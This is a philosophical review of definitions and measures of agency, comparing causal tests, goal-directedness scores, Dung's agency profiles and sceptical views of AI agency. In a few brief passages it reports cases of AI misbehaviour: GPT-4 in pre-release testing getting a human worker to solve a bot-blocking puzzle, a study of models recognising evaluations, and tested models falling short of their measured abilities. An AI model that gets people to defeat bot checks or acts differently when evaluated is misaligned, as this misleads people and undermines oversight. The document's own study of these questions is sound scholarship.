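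### What a system would do if its actions had different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base their definition on experiments such as putting a wall in the object's way. They object that Orseau and colleagues look only at what a system actually does, and so might mistake a coincidence for a goal. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and the water would get through.

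Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit meets the definition, because it would set them differently if it learned that its customers cared more about price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slides the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

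0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts choosing left. The same happens if the experimenter leaves the cheese alone and makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that just likes turning right would keep turning right in both cases.

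The mouse has to be able to learn of the change, so Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before the system settles on a policy from those made too late for it to adjust. They represent the rule behind each event as a separate variable, such as "where the cheese tends to be" or "how the mouse decides", and look for cases where changing one rule changes another. With enough of these experiments, and under certain assumptions, their algorithm can identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives behind them.

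Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether the experimenter includes the process that created it. The thermostat switches a heater on when the room is below 20° and off when the room is warm enough. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit. At 17° the thermostat switches the unit on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the unit running. It cannot adopt the opposite rule, which it now needs, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the unit cools, they would have built a thermostat with the opposite rule. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count that larger system as an agent. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that makes them. Someone who doubts that machines have agency could welcome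 this result, since people did all the adapting.

Kenton and colleagues treat programs trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. They count the training process as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. They generally don't count the finished policy as one, because it no longer changes. It is less clear how this applies to the flight program. Its language model may not change after training, but the program can choose a different ticket if the traveller mentions that an airline has started charging €60 for a suitcase. One could say that the program has adapted to a change in what its purchases lead to, or that it has followed the same fixed rule on a new input.

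*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases what it calls functional agency on this causal idea, and acknowledges that the AI community's conditions for agency are much looser than those for human agency.

### From a verdict to a score

Kenton and colleagues' definition only separates agents from everything else. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, keep the causal setting but return to Dennett's idea of predictive usefulness, which allows for degrees. They measure how much better an observer predicts a system's choices by assuming a goal than by guessing at random:

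score = average ln(probability of the actual choice, given the goal) − ln(1 / number of options)

The measure allows for any level of skill and uses the level that predicts best, so it doesn't assume that every agent is competent. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction from the goal is an 80% chance of a turn towards the cheese, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

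The score has two useful properties. It is zero for any goal that the system's actions can't affect, so a stone scores zero for the goal of getting cheese. Doubling the value of the cheese also doesn't change the score, although it would in a cruder version of the calculation. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. The maximum score grows with the number of choices and options, because a longer task gives more opportunity to collect evidence. A higher score on a larger task therefore needn't mean that the system pursues the goal more strongly.

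The score also mixes effort with ability. If the 80% mouse has a weak sense of smell and is doing the best it can, it still scores only 0.19. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and abilities for a given goal, and calculate

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

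The mouse with the weak nose now scores 1, the value for full goal-directedness. A mouse with a perfect nose and the same 80% record scores 0.6, because it could have found the cheese every time.

### Do these tests admit too much?

The most common objection to all these definitions is that a goal can be found for anything. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, and one can describe doing so as its goal. One could likewise say that a rock has the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. Mathematically, a goal that assigns no value to any outcome makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with anything a system does.

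*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) presents an account of how an agent itself initiates action as more promising than the intentional stance. Such an account would not count a rock as an agent. Dennett's simpler answer is that there is no reason to say a rock wants to be a rock, because saying so doesn't help anyone predict where it will roll.

Abel and colleagues reply that usefulness is itself a standard that someone has to choose. They argue that a system's agency always depends on a "reference frame", a set of prior decisions about what to count. Their argument goes through four conditions for agency that they take largely from the work of Barandiaran and colleagues in 2009:

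- **A boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr described a person holding a stick, which may or may not be part of the person, depending on the activity.
- **Being the source of one's actions.** Here they cite Kenton and colleagues, who say themselves that their results are relative to the variables in the model.
- **A goal.** An observer has to decide which goals are meaningful, as with the rock.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, and otherwise it isn't.

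In a blog post on the causal view, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues accept that agency is relative in this way. They describe Mr Jones, who waters his lawn when the grass needs it. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden. This seems harmless, because a model that included his walking would be used to answer a different question about him.

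Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary. Their examples show that people must choose a frame, but not that every choice is equally good. Speed also depends on the frame of reference, since a passenger sitting still on a train can be moving relative to the station, but physicists can convert one measurement into the other. Nobody has a comparable rule for agency. Abel and colleagues leave a precise definition of frames to later work, and suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be used to choose between them, which is close to Dennett's original position.

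Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise the measurements more directly. Their most troublesome point concerns how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The flight program's goal might be to find the cheapest ticket, or the cheapest ticket from airlines that pay its maker commission. These two goals predict the same purchases unless the cheapest airline pays no commission. An experimenter can arrange such a case to distinguish between them, but she has to think of the alternative goal first, and the number of possible alternatives is unlimited.

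They also consider two mice that each watch what the other does. One mouse's best move then depends on its guess about the other's guess, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits the formal measures in practice, since real programs often deal with people and other programs.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a system's goal can be identified from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which they take as a sign that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. But networks that sort points into two groups are very different from systems that pursue a goal over time, so the result is weak evidence about larger systems.

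They conclude that a score measures the fit between a system and an observer's model of it, rather than an objective property of the system. They don't reject the scores as practical tools, but they would rather study goal-directed behaviour in realistic simulations. A follower of Dennett can accept much of this. The observer supplies the model, but she can't decide how well it will predict the system's future choices.

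### Goals in language models

Everitt and colleagues applied their measure to eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of about 10%, so it made sense to measure each block several times. They also tested each skill separately and used those results to estimate how well a model would do if it used its skills fully. They ran every task and subtask 30 times.

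Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. They all took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. In another, with four blocks, it measured the two tallest four times each and built the best possible tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Encouragement to "really go for it" improved results for the one model whose figures the paper reports, but that model still performed well below its estimated ability.

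The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. This is also some evidence against the view that the scores reflect only the observer's interpretation. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that a proper measure would ideally use hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. They also left out reasoning models, which often invented the simulated world's replies. The eight models tested are now several generations old, so their ranking is of little use for judging current products. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stopped measuring early may have been pursuing another goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short.

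The intentional stance needs beliefs as well as goals. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single number for how strongly a model believes something is enough to reconstruct its answers to several questions. For example, if the flight program puts the chance of a strike at 70%, that figure should also be reflected in whether it pays extra for a refundable ticket. The study finds that the probabilities models state are relatively good measures of such beliefs, especially in more capable models.

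Researchers can easily attribute more to a system than their results support. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises a study which concluded that models can identify when they are being evaluated. The models had read transcripts and judged, with better than chance accuracy, whether these came from an evaluation. In the terms of Orseau and colleagues, the researchers hadn't ruled out a simple device that recognises the style of test questions but doesn't apply this to its own situation.

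Other researchers examine models' internal activity as well as their behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts a model in a grid world and searches its internal activity for beliefs about the grid and multi-step plans, to see whether its moves make sense in light of them. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for explicit representations of goals during multi-step programming tasks. These studies concern more than whether goals predict behaviour, since a thermostat's behaviour can be predicted from the goal of keeping a room at 20° even though it has no internal record of wanting to do so.

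Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, define agency partly by a system's internal states. They argue that, as well as being autonomous and goal-directed, an agent must act on its own beliefs and desires, choose rationally in light of them, and be explainable, meaning that an observer can trace its actions back to those states. The broken thermostat and the rock would not qualify. But how much an observer can trace depends partly on her tools, so a system could become an agent because someone invented a better way to inspect it.

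## Agency profiles that compare people, animals and machines

A definition of agency based only on goals counts both bacteria and people as agents, because goals help to predict what both do, but it leaves out most of what separates them. Some philosophers therefore treat agency as several capacities that a being can have to different degrees. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung 2025), published online in 2024 and then in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, gives a detailed account of this kind. Dung places a system on five dimensions, the same five for bacteria, cats, people and software, and calls the result its agency profile.

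### Dung's five dimensions

Minimal goal-directedness follows Dennett's test of whether it is useful to attribute goals to a system. The system must aim for certain states in many kinds of situation and try to maintain them when something disturbs them. Every living thing qualifies, since even bacteria reliably avoid harmful stimuli. A chess engine also qualifies, but a table and a pocket calculator don't, because neither continuously seeks out any state. Dung also says that the best way to predict a large language model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. This is hard to reconcile with his view of the calculator, since a bare language model also just returns an output and stops.

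High goal-directedness requires what psychologists call goal-directed control. The system represents how valuable outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to them, and uses both to calculate which action has the highest expected value. Under habitual control, it has learned only which actions tend to bring reward. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar, and an experimenter then makes it averse to sugar. A rat with goal-directed control immediately presses less, while a rat acting from habit keeps pressing for a while because it has not yet learned that pressing is no longer worthwhile. Psychologists already run such experiments on animals, and Dung suggests them as a test of goal-directed control. He thinks it is unclear how many species have it.

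Autonomy, in Dung's sense, requires at least the ability to start acting without being told to. A television does nothing until someone switches it on, and ChatGPT does nothing until someone prompts it, but animals and many computer-controlled video game characters act unprompted. A highly autonomous system must also rely more on what it has learned than on what evolution or a designer gave it, and be able to develop goals that no designer intended. Dung's example is the cat, which behaves in varied ways and acquires new preferences during its life.

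Dung takes efficacy and planning from Chan and colleagues, with some changes. Efficacy is what they call directness of impact, applied to goal-directed behaviour. A system has no efficacy if it only gives information to a person who then acts on it. It has low efficacy if it acts while a person supervises and corrects it, and high efficacy if it can achieve its goals in the physical world without help or monitoring. Dung added the emphasis on the physical world, which is why he gives video-game characters low efficacy even though they act constantly.

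For planning, Dung keeps the 2023 wording but asks what a system is able to do instead of what its makers designed or trained it to do. This avoids a problem with language models that plan although nobody trained them to. The minimal form is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which means having learned to seek some things because they lead to others. Scrub jays, which store food for later, have this sensitivity, as do programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn to pass up an immediate reward for a larger total. A spider that spins its web purely by instinct would not count as planning, however many steps the web takes. The high form is the ability to make coherent plans over long periods.

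Dung's fifth dimension, intentionality, has no equivalent in Chan and colleagues' account. It is the capacity to act for reasons, which many philosophers treat as the whole of agency. The philosopher Patrick Butlin had argued that some reinforcement learning systems already act for reasons, because they represent the outcome of each action and how good it would be, and choose accordingly. Dung replies that this is just goal-directed control, which he has already counted. To act for reasons, he suggests, a system needs beliefs and the ability to reflect on its reasons as reasons and then endorse or revise them.

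For beliefs, Dung adopts a test that Newen and Starzak devised for animals. The system's information must be separate enough from its motives to serve different wants. A cat that knows where the food bowl is, for example, should be able to use this knowledge both to eat and to ambush another cat there. The information must also have some internal structure, typically with parts that represent objects and their properties, and the system must adjust it in response to new evidence. Dung thinks some current or near-future AI systems could conceivably pass this test. Reflection is more demanding, and humans are the only beings he confidently credits with intentionality. He says that beliefs and reflection together are enough for acting for reasons, but leaves open whether a system could do so in some simpler way. He also assumes that intentionality doesn't require consciousness, which he acknowledges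 is controversial.

### Why Dung rejects a single scale

By Dung's criteria, the digital assistant that looks up travel options without being asked has more autonomy but less efficacy than the flight program. He thinks there may be no fact about which system has more agency overall, unless one at least equals the other on every dimension and exceeds it on some.

Dung also thinks that no single dimension could suit every use of the word. A biologist who studies how bacteria avoid poison needs only a concept of minimal goal-directedness. Someone who worries that an AI system might accumulate power against its users' wishes has to know whether it can act unprompted, whether it depends on people to carry out its decisions, and how far ahead it can plan. Those who think that agency can give a being moral status may care most about whether it can reflect on its own interests and endorse them. Dung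 takes no position on that claim, but he thinks a profile would make it more precise.

Dung still sets a minimum requirement. A robot that moved at random could start moving by itself and knock over a vase without help, but Dung would not call it an agent, because he thinks real independence requires having goals and pursuing them independently. A system without minimal goal-directedness therefore scores zero on all five dimensions. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) likewise combines minimum requirements with a spectrum of several dimensions.

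Dung claims six virtues for the account. It allows agency to have any origin, including human design, and to depend on any material, including silicon. It distinguishes agency from intelligence and sentience, since a bacterium is a minimal agent but seems to be neither intelligent nor sentient. It fits established usage, because earlier theories connect each of the five dimensions with agency. It is determinate enough for researchers to test by observing behaviour or examining algorithms and training. It is also informative, because a profile describes how agents differ as well as whether something is an agent.

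These virtues are not equally persuasive. Someone who believes that only living things can be agents will see the openness about origin and material as an assumption, which Dung admits it is. He argues in its defense that a definition excluding machines couldn't be used to describe how machines differ from one another. The separation from intelligence is weaker for planning than for the other dimensions, because he expects high planning ability to correlate strongly with general intelligence. Informativeness is probably the strongest of the six, since a researcher would learn very little about a cat or a chess engine from the verdict "agent" or "not an agent".

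### Seven capacities and three levels

Chai and Railton, in the July 2026 version of their paper, also describe agents by "agential profiles", but with seven capacities:

- representing the surroundings, one's own state and the available behaviours
- having or acquiring goals and directing one's resources towards them
- assigning expected values to the available behaviours
- selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis
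- planning and monitoring sequences of actions
- learning from differences between what one expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less without outside control

Chai and Railton's natural example of a low agency profile is a sponge larva, which has only a precursor to a nervous system and cannot plan. It can still swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a suitable place to settle on a coral reef. Their mechanical example is a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room by moving around it and periodically starts itself to check for dust. They see little reason to deny that either is an agent, provided people keep its limitations in mind. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path as the larva, but it doesn't use information about its surroundings to guide its movement.

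The two accounts draw some boundaries differently. Dung makes learning part of high autonomy, while Chai and Railton list it separately. Chai and Railton leave self-reflection out of their seven capacities and reserve it for more sophisticated agents. They also define autonomy as exercising the other six capacities independently, so a system without those capacities could not be autonomous. Dung, by contrast, holds that a system with minimal goals could in principle be high on any of his other four dimensions and low on the rest. In practice, capacities may well develop together. Chai and Railton cite AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and, according to its developers, played better as they removed human input.

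Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposed three levels instead at the IVADO symposium in May 2026. As Facal reports, minimal agency consists of goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency, which Sebo associates most closely with adult humans, adds the ability to assess one's beliefs and desires and revise them in light of reasons. In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) had proposed a scale with separate steps, because the standard philosophical definition seemed to exclude every AI system and the broadest definitions included them all. For a middle step, he suggested the ability to keep track of where someone else last encountered an object. Researchers have used this ability to explain how young children and primates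 succeed at some false-belief tasks.

Levels are simpler than profiles, but they assume that the capacities come in a fixed order. A program that can criticise and revise its own reasoning, but acts only when given a task, might meet part of the requirements for the highest level and still lack some of the autonomy required for the lowest. Sebo himself recommended asking about the specific capacities that matter for a given question, rather than whether AI systems are "really" agents. He also warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who are likewise shaped by their biology and upbringing.

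### A cat, a chess engine and a coding agent

The table below applies Dung's criteria to a cat, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself, and a coding agent sold in 2026, such as Claude Code or Cursor's agent. A coding agent is a language model that uses software tools to write, run and correct programs. Dung describes cats as highly autonomous and says all animals have efficacy. Most of the other placements are inferences from his definitions.

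| Dimension | Cat | Chess engine | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | At least minimal; high if its behaviour changes as soon as a reward loses its value | High: it evaluates positions and calculates which moves lead to them | At least minimal: it tries other ways round an error until the program works |
| Autonomy | High: it acts unprompted and acquires new preferences | Low: it learned its own strategy but waits for someone to start a game | Low: it usually waits for a task, and people set its final goals |
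| Efficacy | High: it catches a mouse without help | None if a person moves the pieces; low if it plays online | Low under supervision; higher if it runs unattended |
| Planning | At least minimal: it can learn to wait where mice come out | Considerable within a game, none outside it | Considerable: it divides a long task into steps and revises them |
| Intentionality | Possibly has beliefs; reflection is doubtful | None: it cannot reflect on its reasons | Uncertain: it can assess its reasons in words |

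The engine's goal-directedness is high because it evaluates future positions and works out how to reach them. That seems to be what Dung requires for goal-directed control, although he lists chess engines only as a minimal example. Whether an engine gets credit for planning depends on how it got its abilities. An older engine, whose programmers wrote all its rules by hand, might look just as many moves ahead and still get no credit, because it learned none of what it uses. This is an odd result for anyone who wants to know what an engine can do, but it fits Dung's view that planning contributes to agency only where there is some flexibility.

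The coding agent's efficacy is also hard to rate. Like the video-game character, it acts on a computer, but a mistake in its code can shut down an online shop, while the character can fall off a cliff without affecting anything outside the game. If "physical" is read strictly, the agent can't have high efficacy unless its code controls machinery. It would fit Dung's purpose better to ask whether a system's effects matter outside the environment in which it acts.

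The agent's place on the intentionality dimension is the least certain. The agent can explain why it chose one solution, consider an objection and change its mind. Dung accepts verbal reasoning as evidence of reflection, along with methods for tracking a system's internal representations. But the model might have produced the explanation after the fact, with no connection to what caused the choice. Researchers would have better evidence if they altered the internal representation of a reason and both the explanation and the choice changed accordingly.

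Dung's comments on language models are mostly about models without tools. He says that they lack efficacy because they only output text, and that a chatbot that can't carry knowledge from one conversation to another has very limited ability to plan over long periods. Both statements were reasonable for the chatbots he had in mind, and he explicitly excluded models that had been "augmented in some way". According to Chai and Railton, by July 2026 most modern AI agents had components for planning, memory and tool use, and companies were already deploying them for software engineering and research. Tools give these systems some efficacy, and memory lets them carry a plan from one session to the next.

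Autonomy has changed less. Chai and Railton note that people still specify most of these systems' goals, and that the systems are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. An engineer can set a coding agent to start work whenever an error report arrives, but it is unclear whether the agent then counts as starting by itself. Dung attributes minimal autonomy to a video-game character, which also moves only after someone launches the game, so perhaps he should attribute it to the coding agent as well.

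### Do the dimensions belong together?

The most serious objection to these accounts is that they group unlike things under one word. Avoiding poison, starting without a prompt and reflecting on one's reasons might have no more in common than a person's height and income, which one could plot on the same chart even though they aren't parts of a single property.

Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* gives some support to this objection. Butterfill thinks philosophers such as Davidson and Velleman, who are usually read as giving conflicting accounts of one thing, describe different ways of explaining action. He thinks neither way fits every case, so there are at least two kinds of purposive action. If he is right, there may also be at least two kinds of agency, and a single profile could make a difference in kind look like a difference in degree.

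The choice of dimensions is also open to dispute. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* collects properties that philosophers, biologists, social scientists, psychologists and AI researchers associate with agency, and reduces them to eight: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity, structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning and temporal coherence. Unlike Dung's list, this one includes embodiment and leaves out efficacy. Crook rates a video recommender as highly goal-directed and structurally coherent but very low in embodiment and reflexivity, and compares it on a chart with a bacterium, a human and an industrial robot. He calls the values rough estimates and says his argument about the risks of such systems doesn't depend on these particular dimensions. A critic could object that his description of the recommender would be just as useful without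 the word "agency".

Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that existing accounts have largely overlooked another dimension of agency, coherence or unity of purpose. Someone at a buffet wants to eat and also wants her friends to think well of her. If she keeps changing which matters more, she may fail at both, however skilfully she pursues each at the time. Shea thinks more complex ways of choosing actions make this kind of failure more likely, so sophisticated agents need coherence more. A coding agent that repeatedly made and undid the same change would lack coherence even if each step were clever.

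Defenders of profiles can reply that calling both a bacterium and a person agents is misleading on its own, but that their profiles show how little the two share. *Social Agency for Artifacts* (Symons and Abumusab, 2024) makes a similar case against definitions that set a single threshold, usually based on the psychology of human adults. A verdict on whether a self-driving car is an agent would not show that it might make good decisions on a motorway and worse ones in a crowded city centre, and have almost no ability to follow local customs. In Lisbon, for example, pedestrians might expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement to let an ambulance pass, while in San Francisco this could alarm them.

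This reply shows that the word needn't mislead, but it doesn't show that the dimensions belong together any more than height and income do. Dung answers that they all concern goals. A system can pursue goals without prompting, pursue them without help, plan for them over long periods, and have its own reasons for pursuing them. Chai and Railton say that their seven capacities form a "functional kind", because together they enable a system to pursue a goal as circumstances change.

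These answers work only if "goal" means the same thing throughout. On Dung's account, a bacterium has a goal because attributing one to it helps predict its behaviour, whereas a person acting for a reason has beliefs she can examine and reject. He treats these as simpler and more demanding forms of agency, but someone persuaded by Butterfill could see them as different things. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* recommends that AI researchers reserve "agent" for systems that can have things "up to" them. That would avoid grouping people with bacteria, but researchers would need another word for what a cat and a coding agent have in common.

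## The view that algorithmic systems lack real agency

Some philosophers see no need for a word that covers both a cat and a coding agent, because they think the coding agent has no agency at all. They give three reasons: programs have no beliefs, desires or intentions; they pursue goals that people have given them; and they do nothing to keep themselves in existence. Someone can accept any one of these reasons and reject the others. A bacterium keeps itself alive but presumably has no beliefs, while a man in a career his father chose for him has beliefs but pursues a goal that someone else gave him.

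### Beliefs, desires and intentions

On the standard philosophical conception, an agent acts for reasons, which usually means wanting something and believing that the action will bring it about. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, argued at the IVADO symposium in May 2026 that language models have no such desires or beliefs and so are not agents in any meaningful sense. Facal reports that she described them as sophisticated statistical systems that reproduce patterns in linguistic data. People naturally explain behaviour by intentions, and she thinks they are wrong to treat behaviour that resembles intentional behaviour as evidence of agency. She also doubted that greater intelligence would automatically make a model an agent.

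Hattiangadi makes her case in more detail in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025). She and Schoubye argue that a model's words mean nothing unless the model has certain beliefs and intentions, and that it cannot have them. These beliefs and intentions can be implicit, since a child can use words without having the concept of meaning. An implicit belief, in their sense, consists of internal representations that correspond to things and vary with the properties of those things. An implicit intention is a connection from such a representation to behaviour. In one of their examples, Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. She means the animal if a thought about the animal explains why she said it.

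They give several reasons why language models fall short even of this. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are often not meaningful units, and gives each token a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether the writer meant the animal or the sports equipment. The network then works only with lists of numbers, called vectors. Since the same kind of network can process brain scans or protein structures, they doubt that it has any way of recording that its vectors stand for language. Training teaches it to predict tokens, so they say that any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens tend to occur together, and any intention it has is to predict the missing one. Sita can tell someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University because she remembers where the F train goes, whereas a model has no memories of New York, only of sequences of tokens.

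The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of processing. Later layers of the network combine each token's vector with those of the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. The description of training fits older models best, because companies now also reward language models for completing tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, and this reward doesn't depend on matching an existing text.

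Hattiangadi and Schoubye's paper is also about what words mean, and action may require less than meaning does. A flight program that doesn't know what "Lisbon" refers to might still contain something that represents the Thursday deadline and makes it reject later flights. By their definition, that would come close to an implicit intention.

### How a program might act for a reason

Patrick Butlin replies with a different kind of system. He claims that some reinforcement learning programs act for reasons, though Dung rejected this claim. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) starts from Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour is action when thought governs it. For example, a bird learns to eat red pellets because they taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and learning connects that state to pecking partly because of this correlation.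 For Dretske, the bird then in effect believes that there are red pellets in front of it, and this belief makes it peck.

Butlin thinks the theory counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, has internal states that correlate with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" in those states because of that correlation. But it isn't pursuing anything, since each answer is simply corrected in training and doesn't affect which picture comes next. Butlin therefore adds that an agent must be capable of instrumental behaviour, which means doing something because of what it contributes later.

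Reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour. Suppose that a program playing a game has time either to pick up a coin worth 2 points or to fetch a key, which is worth nothing but opens a door worth 10. Under a common method called Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After every move it corrects the estimate by

error = R + γ × Q(next action) − Q(action just taken)

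R is the immediate reward, and Q(next action) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for slightly less. The estimates start at zero, and for simplicity the program corrects each error in full. The first time it opens the door, the error is 10 + 0 − 0, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 10. The next time it fetches the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so its estimate for fetching the key rises to 9. That is more than the coin is worth, so from then on the program goes for the key.

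This is enough for what Butlin calls minimal agency. The program fetches the key because of what fetching it leads to, even though it has no representation of what the key does. Butlin requires more for acting for reasons. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) holds that programs can reasonably qualify if they use a model of their environment to perform forward search. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) describes the general pattern, in which a system uses a predictive model of the world to choose actions to maximise expected future reward.

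Before moving in the game, such a program would predict that the key opens the door and that the door leads to 10 points. It would compare this route with the route to the coin and take the first step of the better one. The prediction functions roughly as a belief, and the value of the points functions roughly as a desire. If the program finds out that the door is walled up, it can go for the coin at once. The Q-learner would have to fetch the useless key a few more times before its estimates reflected the change.

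Critics can accept that the program works this way and still deny that it acts for reasons. Dung requires that it also be able to reflect on its reasons. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, describes an at least equally strict test from Elizabeth Anscombe, under which an action is intentional only if the agent can say, from her own point of view, why she did it. The game program cannot give an answer, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would call a language model's answer meaningless. Wong points out that conditions like Anscombe's come from studying healthy human adults, and that many researchers now object to treating them as conditions on agency in general. Anyone who uses her test to exclude programs must also exclude babies and cats or explain why they are exempt.

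Butlin's argument also doesn't automatically cover language models. Most of their early training resembles AlexNet's, because the training process supplies the correct next token each time. A coding agent's output, however, affects its later inputs, and rewards for finishing long tasks might train it to behave instrumentally. Researchers would have to find out for each system whether it searches ahead using an internal model or just writes text that reads like a plan. So Hattiangadi could be right about language models and Butlin right about some game-playing programs.

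Researchers disagree on what evidence would decide such cases. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations and for dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider the methods that match beliefs or desires to a model's internal features too fragile. They want to ground the research in behaviour, but Hattiangadi thinks behaviour alone proves nothing.

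A useful test follows from her own paper, though. She and Schoubye expect models to answer the same question inconsistently, because software picks each token partly at random and every choice constrains the next. A researcher could give the flight program one request in 20 different wordings. If the bookings vary with the wording, that supports their view. If the bookings stay the same, and all change appropriately when the program is told that the Lisbon meeting has moved to Friday, then something in the program is working much as a belief would. A sceptic could still say that it only works like a belief, but would then have to explain what more a belief does.

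### Goals that come from someone else

Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher at McGill University, argued at the symposium that agency involves interactivity, adaptability and self-directedness (pursuing one's own ends within the limits of one's surroundings). AI agents interact and adapt, but people assign their goals, and he doesn't think sophisticated behaviour changes this. One of his examples came from the testing of GPT-4, in which the model got a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots off a website. The model found its own way past the puzzle, but its testers had set the task.

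Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack both basic agency and full autonomy because their goals and values come from outside. A bacterium has basic agency because it keeps adjusting its behaviour to survive. They call the goal-directedness of current AI systems "more apparent than real", because engineers specify in advance what the systems optimise. Full autonomy requires that a person's values be her own and that she be able to examine and revise them. They compare AI systems in this respect to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values on the systems, often including human biases, and the systems cannot criticise them.

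The bacterium fits this argument poorly because it didn't choose survival as its goal and can't take up another. Natural selection produced bodies that act to survive. If an imposed goal rules out basic agency, the bacterium has none either. Formosa and colleagues could answer that survival is good for the bacterium, whereas a cheap ticket doesn't benefit the flight program. But that answer is about who benefits from a goal, and it would hold wherever the goal came from.

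Maud van Lier avoids this difficulty by asking what is "up to" a system. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, she adopts Helen Steward's idea that agents settle things, and that nothing an agent does had to happen. An animal has to eat, but it settles when and how fast to eat and where to look for food. Van Lier's borderline case is the self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system forms hypotheses, designs experiments and has a robot carry them out. It works independently, but within a narrow range, and people have often fixed in advance how it forms hypotheses. She thinks one could call this either autonomy or high-level automation. She also leaves open whether language models are agents, and asks, for example, whether they would need to be able to choose not to respond.

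Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, conclude that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but that future software might be, perhaps by combining existing designs. On their account, three things must influence both what an agent does and which goals it forms: what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the ways of acting available to it, and its environment. For example, it can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, though not whether it sheds hair, while it is not up to a Mars rover whether or how it explores. They deliberately don't require consciousness or life. They also say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves without being authentic, because they seem to react according to their kind rather than anything they have learned individually. The bacterium that Formosa and colleagues use as their model of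 basic agency would therefore fail this test.

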